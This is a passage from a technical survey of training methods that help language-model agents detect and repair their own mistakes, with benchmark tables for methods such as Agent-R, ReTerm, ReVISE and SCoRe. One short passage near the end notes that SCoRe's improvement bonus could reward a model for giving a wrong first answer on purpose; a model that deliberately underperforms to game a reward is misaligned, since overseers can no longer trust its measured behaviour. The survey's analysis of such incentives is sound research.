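| Standard OPD | 20.3% | 20 | 4 |
| PivotOPD, prevention only | 45.8% | 47 | 6 |
| PivotOPD, prevention and recovery | 72.7% | 60 | 0 |

Adding recovery distillation improved results by 26.9 points over prevention alone, with gains on most of the mistakes. This is good evidence that recovery benefits from its own training signal.

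But prevention alone had already added 37.5 points. General skill probably explains part of this. The preventive agent also learned from its own runs, which included situations that followed mistakes. If it mistakenly picked up a tomato and then put it in the microwave, the teacher could flag both actions, and online reinforcement learning would reward any run that recovered. An agent trained to prefer clean expert runs gets much less of this experience.

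Overall success on ALFWorld rose much less, from 72.5% with prevention only to 73.7% with both prevention and recovery. But these figures come from a 1.7-billion-parameter student, while the replay test used the 8-billion-parameter one, so they don't show that a 27-point gain in recovery raises overall success by only about one point.

Recovery matters more when the agent errs more often. In the earlier formula for the success rate, (1 − m) + mρ, raising ρ from 45.8% to 72.7% adds 2.7 points if 10% of runs contain a mistake and 13.5 points if half do. The small student's results also differed widely between tasks, which its average doesn't show. Recovery training raised success from 43.4% to 58.5% on tasks with two objects, but success fell from 71.4% to 55.9% on tasks that involve examining an object under a lamp. On WebShop, adding one recovery turn raised the same student's best validation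 score by 21.5 points.

PivotOPD also raised another model's solve rate on the software problems in SWE-Bench Verified by 3.2 percentage points. That version of PivotOPD used no recovery turns, so the gain is not evidence for or against recovery training.

### Reinforcement learning can change either rate

Online reinforcement learning can improve recovery even when ordinary decisions do not improve. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-4B before and after training with GRPO. They used FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into holes, and DeepCoder-MT, a programming test in which the agent can revise its code over several turns. At each of many shared states, they sampled 16 actions from each version and compared the average quality. They measured quality in FrozenLake by calculating the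 exact value of every move, and in DeepCoder-MT by the share of unit tests the code passed.

| | FrozenLake | DeepCoder-MT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary states where the trained agent chose better | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| States after an inserted error where it chose better | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Success after an inserted error, untrained | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| Success after an inserted error, trained | 51.3% | 38.5% |

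The trained agent did better than the untrained one after an error but no better at ordinary states, so a general improvement in single decisions cannot explain its advantage. Its lead in overall success also shrank when it had few turns, and disappeared on some tasks, as one would expect if much of that lead came from repairs that take extra turns. However, the researchers inserted the errors themselves, and these may be easier to repair than the agent's own.

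*ReflectPO* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for Reinforce++, another online method. Training Qwen3-8B with it reduced the number of errors but left recovery rates largely unchanged. ReflectPO, which adds guidance from reflections, reduced errors further and raised two measures of recovery by 2.5 and 2.7 points over Reinforce++. A judge model looked for errors in each agent's own runs, so the agents were not compared on the same errors. If the errors that remained after training were harder to recover from, the unchanged recovery rate could hide some improvement.

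### What carries over to DPO

PivotOPD combines distillation with online reinforcement learning and uses no preference pairs, so its percentages do not estimate what DPO would achieve. The importance of training at the states that follow a mistake does apply to DPO.

When a DPO pair consists of two actions at the same state and training can adjust each logit separately, the gradient given earlier pushes up the preferred action's logit by β σ(−M), regardless of that action's probability. Chen and Yuille derive the same result for the start of training, when the push is β/2. Like recovery distillation, DPO can therefore teach a rare repair as strongly as a common one, but only if someone supplies the repair as the preferred action.

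A literature search found no replay test of an agent trained with DPO on whole successful and failed runs. Ko and colleagues' test with altered BabyAI runs is similar, but their DPO agent learned from branching pairs, and the altered action was arbitrary.

The nearest test that starts from realistic errors is *ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026). This benchmark gives an agent a partly executed plan of tool calls, some of which can run in parallel. The plan or the tool results contain at least one error, and the agent must write a diagnosis and a revised plan. Guan, Yin and Shen fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on good responses, then trained it with DPO on 3,187 pairs. Each pair contained two responses to the same task whose scores differed by more than 5 points out of 15.

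| Qwen3-8B, starting from an error | Untrained | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed, recent error | 91.8% | 92.4% | 94.3% |
| Task completed, errors spread over several rounds | 91.4% | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| Efficiency of tool use, recent error | 20.4 | 21.3 | 26.2 |

After DPO, the agent failed about a quarter less often than after SFT and wasted fewer tool calls. These measures don't rely on the judge model that scored the training responses. The result shows that DPO can improve recovery when both responses in each pair start from an error, but not that ordinary success–failure pairs would do the same.

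Chen and Yuille include a few such states in their training. They insert a failed tool call into an expert's history and train the model to prefer the expert's next action, preceded by a remark that the last call failed. In the published example, the inserted call changes nothing, so the agent only has to continue as if it had never happened. They did not test recovery separately. Leaving out these examples lowered the 2B model's score by 1.7 points under normal conditions and by 7 points when they altered the prompt or tool descriptions, which suggests that the examples make the model more robust to changes in wording and context.

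*UI-TARS* (2025) describes a model that operates graphical interfaces and was trained with DPO on pairs that contrast a mistaken action with a corrected one at the same state. *GUITAR* (2026) compares the 7-billion-parameter version before and after this training and finds that failures shifted from some states to others rather than decreasing evenly. The worst fifth of states before and after DPO still overlapped heavily, with an average score of 0.78, where 1 means identical sets. This is one pair of models, and the test did not start from mistakes, but it shows why a single success rate can miss what DPO changes.

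### How well current models recover

Recovery rates vary widely among recent models, even among those that complete similar numbers of tasks. In *GTAGym*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 150 tasks based on missions in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. They marked the first relevant error in each run by hand and checked whether the agent was making progress again within ten decisions. GPT-6-Astra recovered from 65.7% of these errors, GPT-6.1-Sol from 49.3%, and the other four models from between 21.6% and 25.6%.

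With text instructions, the two GPT models completed almost the same share of tasks, 66.4% and 66.0%, despite the 16-point gap in their recovery rates. Sol may have made fewer errors, or more of Astra's recoveries may have come too late to save the task. The comparison doesn't show which, because each model faced its own errors rather than a shared set. Most errors were problems of physical control, such as turning too late or continuing to accelerate against a wall, so the recovery rates may not apply to shopping or office work.

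ParaRecover measures finding an error separately from fixing it efficiently. A judge model scored each diagnosis and each revised plan out of 100, and its individual ratings matched human ones 81% of the time. The table shows results on recent errors for four of the models tested.

| Model | Diagnosis | Replanning | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.1 | 25.7 | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.8 | 41.2 | 92.6% |
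| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9 | 55.2 | 94.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-pro | 72.4 | 58.2 | 94.1% |

Guan and colleagues conclude that models locate errors better than they replan. The two scores use different criteria, so comparing them directly is risky, but the rankings support treating diagnosis and replanning as separate skills. GPT-5.2 had the best diagnosis score of the 17 model configurations but scored 17 points lower than DeepSeek-V4-pro on replanning. Completion rates barely reflect these differences, because an agent can still finish after repeating calls or taking a long detour. Replanning scores also penalise unnecessary changes and extra rounds.

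The researchers examined two models by type of error, and unnecessary tool calls were the hardest for both to diagnose. Such calls usually return a normal result, as taking the tomato does, so the agent has no error message to react to.

Repairing some errors is often not enough to complete a task. Duan and colleagues found that, in 727 runs with errors, agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from only some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. Easier tasks probably account for part of the 60%, since their errors are also easier to repair. Because agents that recovered from only some errors usually failed, a replay test should let the agent continue to the end of the task instead of stopping once it has repaired the chosen mistake.

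## Training on runs that contain a mistake and its repair

Clean expert runs contain no repairs, and an agent that hardly ever repairs a mistake will not produce many examples for itself. Trainers who want such examples have to construct them. Most start from a failed run, cut it somewhere after the mistake, and attach a continuation that completes the task. Write h for the history up to the cut, including the mistake, and c₁, c₂, … for the actions in the continuation. The usual loss is

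L = −[log π(c₁ | u, h) + log π(c₂ | u, h, c₁, o₁) + …]

These methods apply behavior cloning to the part of a run that follows a mistake. The mistake is part of the input but is excluded from the loss, so training makes the repair more likely without directly making the mistake more likely. The methods differ mainly in where they cut the run, who writes the continuation, and whether the input includes a warning that something has gone wrong.

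### Where the repair comes from

*Agent-R* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) takes the mistake and its repair from the same search tree. The agent explores each task many times, producing runs that share an opening and then diverge. Runs with a low reward count as bad. Good runs must score above a threshold that rises with each training round, so that they become closer to perfect.

Yuan and colleagues have the agent judge each action in its own bad run and cut the run after the first one it considers wrong. They then insert a sentence of reflection, drawn at random from ten they wrote by hand, and attach the good branch. They compute the loss on the reflection and the good branch. Attaching the good branch to the end of the whole bad run would be simpler, but it would teach the agent to correct itself only after it had finished failing.

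The cut therefore falls at the first error the agent can recognise, which may not be the first error it made. If the agent doesn't notice that a tomato is not an egg, for example, the cut may not come until it reaches the microwave. Yuan and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the examples stay within the agent's current ability. They repeat the procedure for three rounds, and as the agent improves, it should be able to recognise earlier errors.

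However, the splice can leave out the step that undoes the mistake, because the good branch starts from the point where the two runs diverged, before the mistake. If the agent has picked up the tomato and the good branch begins with picking up the egg, the joined run never puts the tomato back, since neither branch contains that step. The splice works best for mistakes that change nothing, such as repeating a useless command, and Yuan and colleagues report that their agents get stuck in fewer loops.

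Yuan and colleagues report that Agent-R scored 5.59% above earlier methods across WebShop, ScienceWorld and TextCraft, a crafting game. Cutting the bad run at the first recognised error worked better than waiting until its end. But the gains may not carry over to other tasks. In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) retrained Agent-R on Qwen3-8B and tested it on five tool-use benchmarks. It averaged 40.1, compared with 40.2 for the untrained model, and did better on two benchmarks and worse on three. This is only moderate evidence against Agent-R, because they were testing a rival to their own method on tasks unlike the original ones.

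Restoring the actual failed state avoids the gap in the splice, because the continuation has to deal with whatever the mistake left behind. *ReTerm* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that type commands into a Linux terminal. Qwen3.5-9B attempts each task several times inside a virtual machine. After each attempt, the trainer saves a snapshot of the machine before running the task's tests, so the tests cannot alter the saved state.

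A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then continues from each failed snapshot. It is given the task and the failed run, and is told that the attempt failed but not which tests it failed. Its instructions are to inspect what the attempt left behind, reread the task, find the cause with its own new test, and decide what to keep, repair or discard.

Xie and colleagues put these continuations through four filters:

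- The final state must pass the task's tests.
- The messages and tool calls must have the correct format.
- The teacher must not have broken an explicit constraint in the task.
- The teacher must not have kept repeating a failed action without a meaningful change.

Simple rules handle the first two. For the others, rules flag suspicious runs and another model reviews them. About 10,000 recoveries remain. Xie and colleagues use 6,000 of them for cloning and another 4,000 tasks for reinforcement learning.

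The reinforcement learning stage, ReTerm-GRPO, adds recovery tasks to ordinary GRPO. When the agent fails a task, the trainer can save the final state and later have the agent try 16 times to recover from it. GRPO compares these attempts with one another. They all start from the same failed history, so differences in their rewards cannot come from having avoided the original mistake. Each update combines two groups of recovery attempts with eight groups of ordinary ones.

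| Training of Qwen3.5-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|
| None | 20.2% |
| Cloning of recovery runs | 25.8% |
| Standard GRPO | 28.0% |
| ReTerm-GRPO | 34.8% |

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, so ReTerm-GRPO solved about six more than standard GRPO. The improvement from cloning is harder to interpret, because the experiment has no control agent that cloned DeepSeek-V4-Pro's successful runs from a clean start. Imitating a stronger model could explain some or all of that gain.

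The recovery examples also begin with a notice that the previous attempt failed, so they train the agent to find and repair a problem after a warning, but not to notice one unprompted. Ordinary Terminal-Bench tasks give no such warning. The trained agent's higher score on them could come from the repair skill carrying over to unannounced errors, or from better general problem-solving. The latter probably plays some part, since the full training also raised the model's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from 73.3% to 93.3%.

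Agents trained with ReTerm-GRPO recovered more often than those trained with standard GRPO from all five types of error examined, according to a judge model supplemented by manual checks. Their recovery rates were still 32% or lower for every type except mistakes in using commands. However, each agent faced its own errors rather than a shared set.

### Recovery runs compared with successful runs

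Hu and colleagues ran the control that ReTerm lacks. They trained one copy of a model on recoveries and another on the same amount of text from successful runs of the same workflows. The workflows link several desktop applications, so an agent might have to count the award categories in a document and then order that many trophies.

When an agent fails, the researchers find its earliest uncorrected mistake by comparing its run with a reference record, which gives the correct value at each step of the workflow. They repair any unrelated earlier mistakes so that each history contains only one mistake. They then cut the run at up to six points, from 0 to 25 steps after the mistake.

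To create training examples, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B continues a run from the point where it was cut, with a hint about which earlier step was wrong. If eight attempts fail, the hint also gives the evidence that contradicts that step. After eight more failures, it also identifies the affected data. If another eight attempts fail, a teacher model tries once. The researchers keep the first continuation that completes the task and remove the hint and any text that depends on it. This produced 8,577 examples averaging 60 steps. Like PivotOPD, the procedure uses hints to obtain repairs that the model would rarely produce alone.

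In the test, the agent takes over a failed run without being warned about the mistake. The error awareness rate (EAR) is the share of these runs in which the agent shows that it has recognised a problem in the earlier work. A judge model decides this by reading the agent's first three passages of reasoning after the takeover, together with a human description of the mistake. Deciding to redo earlier work because something looks wrong is enough, even if the agent doesn't name the exact error. General caution doesn't count, nor does noticing a mistake made after the takeover.

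The rubric score measures how much of the task the agent completes. Pass@3 is the share of cases in which at least one of three runs meets every requirement. The table shows recovery results averaged over the six cut points, along with Pass@3 from a clean start on two other benchmarks, MyPCBench and Odysseys. The workflows are based on tasks from MyPCBench, while Odysseys uses live websites outside the training environment.

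| Training data | EAR | Rubric score | Pass@3 after a mistake | Clean start, MyPCBench | Clean start, Odysseys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 5.0% | 0.2% | 9.2% | 24.1% |
| Successful runs | 23.6% | 10.7% | 0.3% | 13.8% | 28.4% |
| Recovery runs | 35.2% | 16.1% | 1.9% | 24.5% | 34.9% |

Training on successful runs raised the EAR by 3.7 points, while training on recoveries raised it by 15.3. This is the clearest evidence so far that seeing repairs matters, because the environment and the amount of training text were the same. But successful runs alone produced about half of the improvement in the rubric score, so some of the agent's progress after a mistake must come from being better at the work in general.

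EAR could rise because the agent has learned to express suspicion more often, with or without a reason. The measure covers only histories that contain a mistake, so it does not count false alarms. But expressing doubt without a reason would not raise the rubric score or the clean-start results, so the agent must also have learned something more useful from the recovery runs.

Complete recovery remained rare, especially from later points. Training on recoveries raised Pass@3 from 1.2% to 4.7% when the agent took over immediately after the mistake. When it took over 20 or 25 steps after the mistake, Pass@3 stayed at zero, although EAR roughly doubled at both points. By the last takeover point, the mistake is no longer among the 20 screenshots the agent keeps, so the agent may notice that an order is wrong but be unable to see which earlier choice caused it.

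Stronger agents can also notice mistakes more often without repairing them more often. GPT-5.5's EAR rose from 16.2% at the 20-step takeover point to 21.0% at the 25-step point, but its Pass@3 fell from 25.5% to 18.9%. The mistakes tested at the two points differ somewhat, because the later point includes only those that stayed hidden for longer. When Hu and colleagues averaged individual runs across six agents, 15.6% of runs with expressed awareness succeeded, compared with 12.2% of those without it.

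These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, but the data would also suit DPO. The original failed continuation and the successful recovery follow the same history, so they can form a preference pair. Training on such pairs would show whether learning from the contrast with the failed continuation improves on imitating the recovery alone.

### Repair or tolerance of a messy history

Chen and Yuille apply DPO to single actions without running the environment. At each step of an expert run, they sample four actions from the current agent and discard any that are invalid or amount to the same decision as the expert's. The expert's action is the preferred one, and the most likely remaining sample is the rejected one. They resample over five rounds, so the rejected actions reflect the mistakes the agent is likely to make at that stage of training.

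Qwen3.5-9B's success rate on τ-bench retail rose from 21.7% after cloning to 41.4%, about the same as GRPO's 40.0%. Each training step took 1.6 times as long as a cloning step, compared with 13.6 times for GRPO. The method depends on a cloning term that keeps the expert's actions likely. The 2B model scored 90.9 on StableToolBench with this term but 72.5 without it, which is worse than the 83.4 it reached by cloning reformatted expert runs. This is consistent with likelihood displacement being a problem even when the two actions share a state.

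Chen and Yuille acknowledge that the method trains only at states from the expert runs. The recovery examples described earlier keep the same preferred action a⁺ and rejected action a⁻ but replace the history h with h′, which also contains an error and its correction.

Training on this pair teaches the agent to continue well after a corrected mistake more directly than it teaches the agent to correct one. The correction is already in h′, so the loss does not train the agent to produce it. An agent that ignored the inserted steps and acted as it would at h could do as well on this pair as one that understood what had gone wrong.

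The ablation results fit this interpretation. Leaving out the recovery histories hurt performance mainly when Chen and Yuille altered the prompts or tool descriptions. Leaving out the reformatted tool calls, which are unrelated to recovery, had a similar effect. Without them, the 2B model scored 2.4 points lower under normal conditions and 10.2 points lower after such changes.

That tolerance is still useful because an agent has to resume looking for the egg after putting the tomato back, and one trained only on histories without mistakes might be confused by the earlier error. To teach the repair itself, the trainer would have to move the comparison back one step, to the moment just after the mistake. This requires knowing how the environment responds to the mistake, which Chen and Yuille's method avoids to save resources.

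### Why more errors and repairs may not help

In one comparison, training on successful runs with more errors produced slightly worse agents. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, had DeepSeek-V3.2 attempt each of about 1,100 difficult terminal tasks five times. They put each task's shortest successful run in one training set and its longest in another, trained separate student models on the two sets, and tested them on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

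| | Shortest successes | Longest successes |
|---|---|---|
| Average turns | 8.9 | 12.2 |
| Average turns with an error | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| Score of Qwen3-8B student | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| Score of Qwen3-32B student | 13.9% | 12.7% |

Averaged over three trials, the differences amount to about one task out of 89. That is weak evidence that the extra errors did harm, but better evidence that adding errors and recoveries alone does not bring a large improvement.

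Yang and colleagues also removed every run whose terminal output contained an error message. The 32B student trained on 1,700 of DeepSeek-V3.2's remaining runs scored 19.1%, close to the 20.6% it reached when trained on 8,100 unfiltered runs. Students trained on the other three teachers' runs on the same tasks still did worse. So visible errors and recoveries cannot explain why DeepSeek-V3.2 was the best teacher.

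This seems to conflict with the large benefit of recovery runs in CUA-Recovery. One difference is that Yang and colleagues' student models imitate the whole run, including the commands that cause errors, so each extra recovery also trains them on an extra mistake. In CUA-Recovery and ReTerm, the mistake appears only in the input. Repeating the experiment on the longest runs with the error turns left out of the loss would show how much this difference matters.

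The kinds of repair also differ. The longest successful run may just be roundabout, and only about a third of its extra turns contain errors. Many terminal errors produce a message, so the agent gets little practice at finding hidden problems. Hu and colleagues select mistakes that caused a task to fail, often without any immediate sign, and keep only continuations in which the task then succeeds.

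The tests also measure different things. Yang and colleagues' students start with a clean terminal, so training on the longest runs could have improved their recovery rate while also making mistakes more common, leaving the final score almost unchanged. This cannot be the full explanation, because recovery training in CUA-Recovery also raised scores on tests with a clean start.

Recovery runs may help mainly because they contain useful checks. Yang and colleagues measured how often an agent inspected a relevant file or folder before acting on it. The 32B student scored 14.6% when trained on successful runs with more of these checks, and 11.8% when trained on successful runs of the same tasks with fewer. Excluding inspection turns from the loss, while keeping them in the input, lowered another student's score from 20.6% to 13.8%.

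This would fit both results. To recover from a hidden mistake, an agent has to reopen earlier work and compare it with the task, so good recovery runs are likely to contain many checks. Checking could also improve performance from a clean start, because it helps an agent avoid mistakes as well as find them. The longest terminal runs had more errors but a slightly smaller share of actions supported by a relevant check, 14.8% compared with 15.5%.

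A capable student can learn this behaviour even from failed runs. The 32B model scored 16.1% after training on 2,500 of DeepSeek-V3.2's failed runs, compared with 15.4% after training on 8,100 of Claude Opus 4.6's successful ones. The 8B model scored only 3.5% after training on the failed runs. When Yang and colleagues prompted Claude to inspect files before changing them, training on the new runs raised the 32B model's score to 19.5%. The way an agent works can therefore affect a student's score more than whether each run succeeds.

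### Turning contrasts into written skills

Agent-Reflex uses pairs of successful and failed runs to write advice instead of computing a preference loss. Dong and colleagues build 557 simulated services with databases and tools, and make some tool calls return errors based on 24,510 real error messages. Nine models attempt the tasks. An analyser then compares successes and failures on the same task and turns recurring mistakes into 1,170 "reflection skills", each a rule linking a bad pattern to a corrective action.

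The skills then help the agent generate three sets of training examples:

- For self-reflection, the trainer restores the environment to just before the first wrong turn and adds the relevant skill to the prompt.
- For skill recovery, the agent starts the whole task again with the skill in its prompt.
- For user-centred reflection, a simulated user tells the agent what it did wrong, and the agent continues.

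In each case, the trainer keeps only continuations that complete the task and removes the skill from the input. The simulated user's correction stays in the input because a real user could supply it.

These examples do not all teach an agent to undo its own mistakes, despite their names. Skill recovery restarts from the beginning, so once the skill is removed, the example is an ordinary successful run. In self-reflection, the environment no longer contains the effects of the first wrong turn, so the agent may be learning to make a better choice at that point. It can still learn to handle earlier tool errors. The user-centred examples teach the agent to respond to a mistake, but only after someone else has pointed it out.

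A final stage combines reinforcement learning with distillation. The agent attempts tasks without the skills, sometimes with faulty tools. A copy of the agent with the relevant skills in its prompt then scores the agent's tokens, and training makes the high-scoring tokens more likely. Dong and colleagues call this stage ORPO, but it is unrelated to the preference-training method of the same name.

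The resulting 8B agent averaged 58.6 on five tool-use benchmarks, up from 40.2 before training, while the next-best trained 8B agent averaged 53.6. On AgentNoiseBench, which adds faulty tool responses and difficult user behaviour to two existing benchmarks, it averaged 29.1, up from 12.3 before training. Removing the self-reflection examples lowered scores on the two parts of AgentNoiseBench by 4.6 and 3.4 points, more than removing either of the other sets of examples did.

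Much of the improvement under noise seems to come from greater general ability. On the τ² part of the benchmark, the trained agent kept 74% of its clean score under noise, while the untrained model kept 77%. On the VitaBench part, the trained agent kept 70% and the untrained model 39%, which suggests that training improved robustness there. Both tests introduce problems from outside, such as a failed tool call. An agent could handle those well and still overlook its own wrong choice when the reply looks normal.

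## Preference training on the act of correcting

Training a model to imitate corrections teaches it to write them, but never shows it the alternative of leaving the work as it is. A preference pair can show both options, with the correction preferred when the first answer was wrong and the unchanged answer preferred when it was right. Most research on such pairs uses models that answer a single question, usually in mathematics, and then decide whether to revise.

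### Learning when to revise, then how

*ReVISE* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to finish each answer with one of two markers, one to end the response and the other to begin a revision. In one example, carrots cost $120 and their price rises by $6 a year for three years. The model adds $6 only twice and answers $132. It then produces the revision marker, reworks the problem and gets $138.

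To build the pairs, the trainer has a cloned model attempt each problem several times and checks the answers. Training has two stages.

| | First answer | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | Right | Stop | Revise |
| | Wrong | Revise | Stop |
| Stage 2 | Right | Stop | Revise |
| | Wrong | Revise, then give the dataset's solution | Stop |

The first stage teaches the model when to revise, and the second adds the revision itself. Both use the same loss. For a context c, a preferred continuation y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, it is

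L = −log π(y⁺ | c) − λ log σ(M)

where M is the DPO margin between y⁺ and y⁻, and λ is 0.1. The first term is ordinary cloning. A wrong first answer belongs to the context, so the loss never trains the model to produce it. A right first answer belongs to the continuation, so the cloning term also makes the model more likely to solve the problem at the first attempt.

The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Rejection sampling here means training the model to imitate its own correct answers along with the dataset's solutions.

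| Training | Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | Llama-3.2-1B, MATH-500 | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 22.1% | 10.4% | 27.8% |
| Rejection sampling | 26.2% | 12.6% | 30.8% |
| ReVISE | 28.1% | 13.4% | 33.6% |

ReVISE beats rejection sampling by 1 to 3 points. The order of training matters more. When the 1B model trained on all the pairs at once instead of in two stages, it scored 22.6% on GSM8K, about the same as after cloning alone. It was also worse at judging its own answers. Lee and colleagues measure this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC was 71%, compared with 76% for two-stage training. Removing the DPO term lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 10.3%.

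Lee and colleagues also tested whether the model uses its first attempt. Whenever it produced the revision marker, they either kept the first answer, discarded it and sampled a new one, or let the model revise. Revising gave the highest accuracy. The comparison somewhat favours revision, because the new answers were sampled randomly while the revisions always took the most likely token. The second stage had also trained the model to write the dataset's solutions only after a revision marker, so second attempts might be better even if the model does not diagnose the first. Replacing the first attempt with a wrong answer to a different problem would help test whether it does.

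Lee and colleagues don't report how often ReVISE spoils right answers. The model can't spoil an answer it stops on, but an AUROC of 76% means that it often confuses right answers with wrong ones. This does little harm to a weak model, which has few right answers to spoil. By the earlier formula, revision raises accuracy if (1 − A₁)f is greater than A₁b, where A₁ is first-attempt accuracy, f is the share of wrong answers fixed and b is the share of right answers spoiled. If A₁ is 25%, f only has to exceed a third of b, but if A₁ is 90%, f has to exceed nine times b. Revision behavior that helps a 1B model could therefore harm a much stronger one.

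### Pairs that also protect good answers

Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *ARIES*, a method they later renamed EVOLVE, build protection against spoiled answers into the loss. Their data are ordinary chat preferences, each with a better response y⁺ and a worse one y⁻. The model sees one response and a prompt asking it to improve on it. Let v(y₁→y₂) be the DPO margin of y₂ over y₁ when y₁ is the response in view. The refinement loss is

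L = [½ − v(y⁻→y⁺)]² + [½ + v(y⁺→y⁻)]²

The first term trains the model, when shown the worse response, to prefer the better one over repeating the worse one. The second trains it, when shown the better response, to prefer repeating it over switching to the worse one. Each term is a square that is smallest when its margin is one half, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows. The full loss adds ordinary DPO, which improves direct answers.

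The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's results before and after three rounds of revision. AlpacaEval 2 compares chat responses with those of a GPT-4 model.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 win rate, direct | After revision | MATH accuracy, direct | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 16.7% | 12.6% | 35.1% | 34.6% |
| DPO, two further rounds | 33.5% | 27.8% | 36.7% | 36.3% |
| EVOLVE, cloning stage only | 15.5% | 18.6% | 32.8% | 45.5% |
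| EVOLVE, after all rounds | 46.8% | 63.3% | 48.7% | 50.1% |

Ordinary DPO made the model better at answering but did not teach it to revise. Its win rate fell after revision, but not when the benchmark corrected for length (34.1% before and 34.5% after, in the second row), so the revised responses were probably shorter rather than worse. EVOLVE's responses improved with revision both with and without the length correction.

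In mathematics, EVOLVE's preference training mostly improved first answers. Their accuracy rose by 16 points after the cloning stage, while that of revised answers rose by less than 5, so the benefit of revising shrank from 12.7 points to 1.4. Zeng and colleagues attribute the plateau to a lack of mathematical training data. They do not report separately how often revision corrected a wrong answer and how often it spoiled a right one.

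*SVSR* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports both. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which answers questions about images, first learns to imitate 5,000 solutions in which GPT-4o alternates between solving, checking and correcting. It is then trained with "semi-online" DPO. At intervals, the current model writes several solutions to each problem, and a stronger model ranks them by their final answer, their logic and the quality of their checks. The best and worst solutions form new preference pairs, which are added to a store of recent pairs. The reference model stays fixed.

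| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Wrong steps or answers noticed | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Average on six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.2% | 10.2% | 1.2% | 57.9 |
| After cloning | 61.9% | 16.8% | 5.3% | 59.8 |
| After semi-online DPO | 69.2% | 23.1% | 2.9% | 62.5 |

Cloning corrections made the model fix more wrong answers, but also made it spoil over four times as many right ones. DPO increased the fixes further and nearly halved the number of right answers spoiled, though that number was still higher than before training. This is the best evidence here that preference training can make correction more selective. However, the DPO stage also added about 20,000 new examples and a stronger model's judgement, and no control model was trained to clone the preferred solutions.

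### Why correction examples can fail to teach correction

A model may learn little from imitating corrections, as in the 2024 experiment by Kumar and colleagues described earlier. After fine-tuning on wrong answers followed by right ones, Gemini 1.5 Flash got 52.4% of MATH problems right on the first attempt and 54.2% on the second. When the training data also included examples in which both answers were right, which should have taught the model to keep right answers, it stopped changing any answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right and scored 55.0% on both attempts.

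Kumar and colleagues call this "behaviour collapse", in which the model learns to give its best answer first and then change it only superficially or not at all. They measured it with the edit distance between the two responses, divided by their combined length. The untrained model sometimes rewrote its answer heavily, while the fine-tuned models often made no edits. Copying is easy to learn from these examples because, if most of the second solution resembles the first, a model can predict much of the text by repeating what it just wrote.

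Training the model on its own corrections did not solve the problem. Kumar and colleagues sampled two-attempt transcripts, kept those that went from wrong to right, and trained the model to imitate them over three rounds. Accuracy then fell from 55.4% on the first attempt to 41.2% on the second, because the model changed about 35% of its right answers to wrong ones. Every training example began with a wrong answer, so none showed the model when to leave an answer unchanged.

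The other failure is distribution shift. Fine-tuning changes the mistakes a model makes, so the mistakes in its training data no longer match its own. Kumar and colleagues found that, during training, their model became better at correcting the original model's first attempts but worse at correcting its own.

The same gap appeared in programming. Fine-tuning on wrong-then-right pairs raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's success at repairing another model's programs from 47.3% to 59.8%. On a different benchmark, where it revised its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% on the first attempt to 54.3% on the second. A test that uses only mistakes collected in advance can therefore make a model look much better at self-correction than it is.

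### Reinforcement learning with a bonus for improvement

Online reinforcement learning trains the model on mistakes it currently makes, because it produces new first attempts throughout training, but this does not prevent collapse. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second answer, both attempts became more accurate, but the gap between them did not grow, and the model soon stopped changing its answers. On the training problems, the model receives the same reward for repeating a correct first answer as for correcting a mistake.

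Their method, SCoRe, makes the first of these strategies less attractive. Let r₁ and r₂ be the rewards for the two attempts, each 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Stage I maximises

E[r₂] − β₂ KL(π ‖ π₀), with the KL penalty on the first attempt only

The penalty keeps first answers close to the original model's, so a higher reward has to come mainly from better second answers. Stage II trains both attempts and adds a bonus for improvement:

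r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

along with a weaker KL penalty on both attempts. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), which reimplements SCoRe as a baseline, sets α to 10. The total rewards are then as follows.

| First answer, then second | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, right | 1 | 11 |
| Right, right | 2 | 2 |
| Right, wrong | 1 | −9 |

The bonus strongly rewards corrections and penalises changing a right answer to a wrong one. It could also encourage a model to get the first answer wrong deliberately, since a wrong answer followed by a right one gets a higher reward than two right ones. That does not seem to have happened on MATH, where first-attempt accuracy rose.

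The table gives results for MATH and for HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The last two columns convert Kumar and colleagues' figures into shares of the first answers that were wrong and of those that were right.

| Test and training | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, untrained | 52.6% | 41.4% | 10% | 30% |
| MATH, wrong-then-right cloning | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11% | 7% |
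| MATH, SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 15% | 2% |
| HumanEval, untrained | 53.7% | 56.7% | 17% | 9% |
| HumanEval, wrong-then-right cloning | 56.1% | 54.3% | 10% | 11% |
| HumanEval, SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 32% | 6% |

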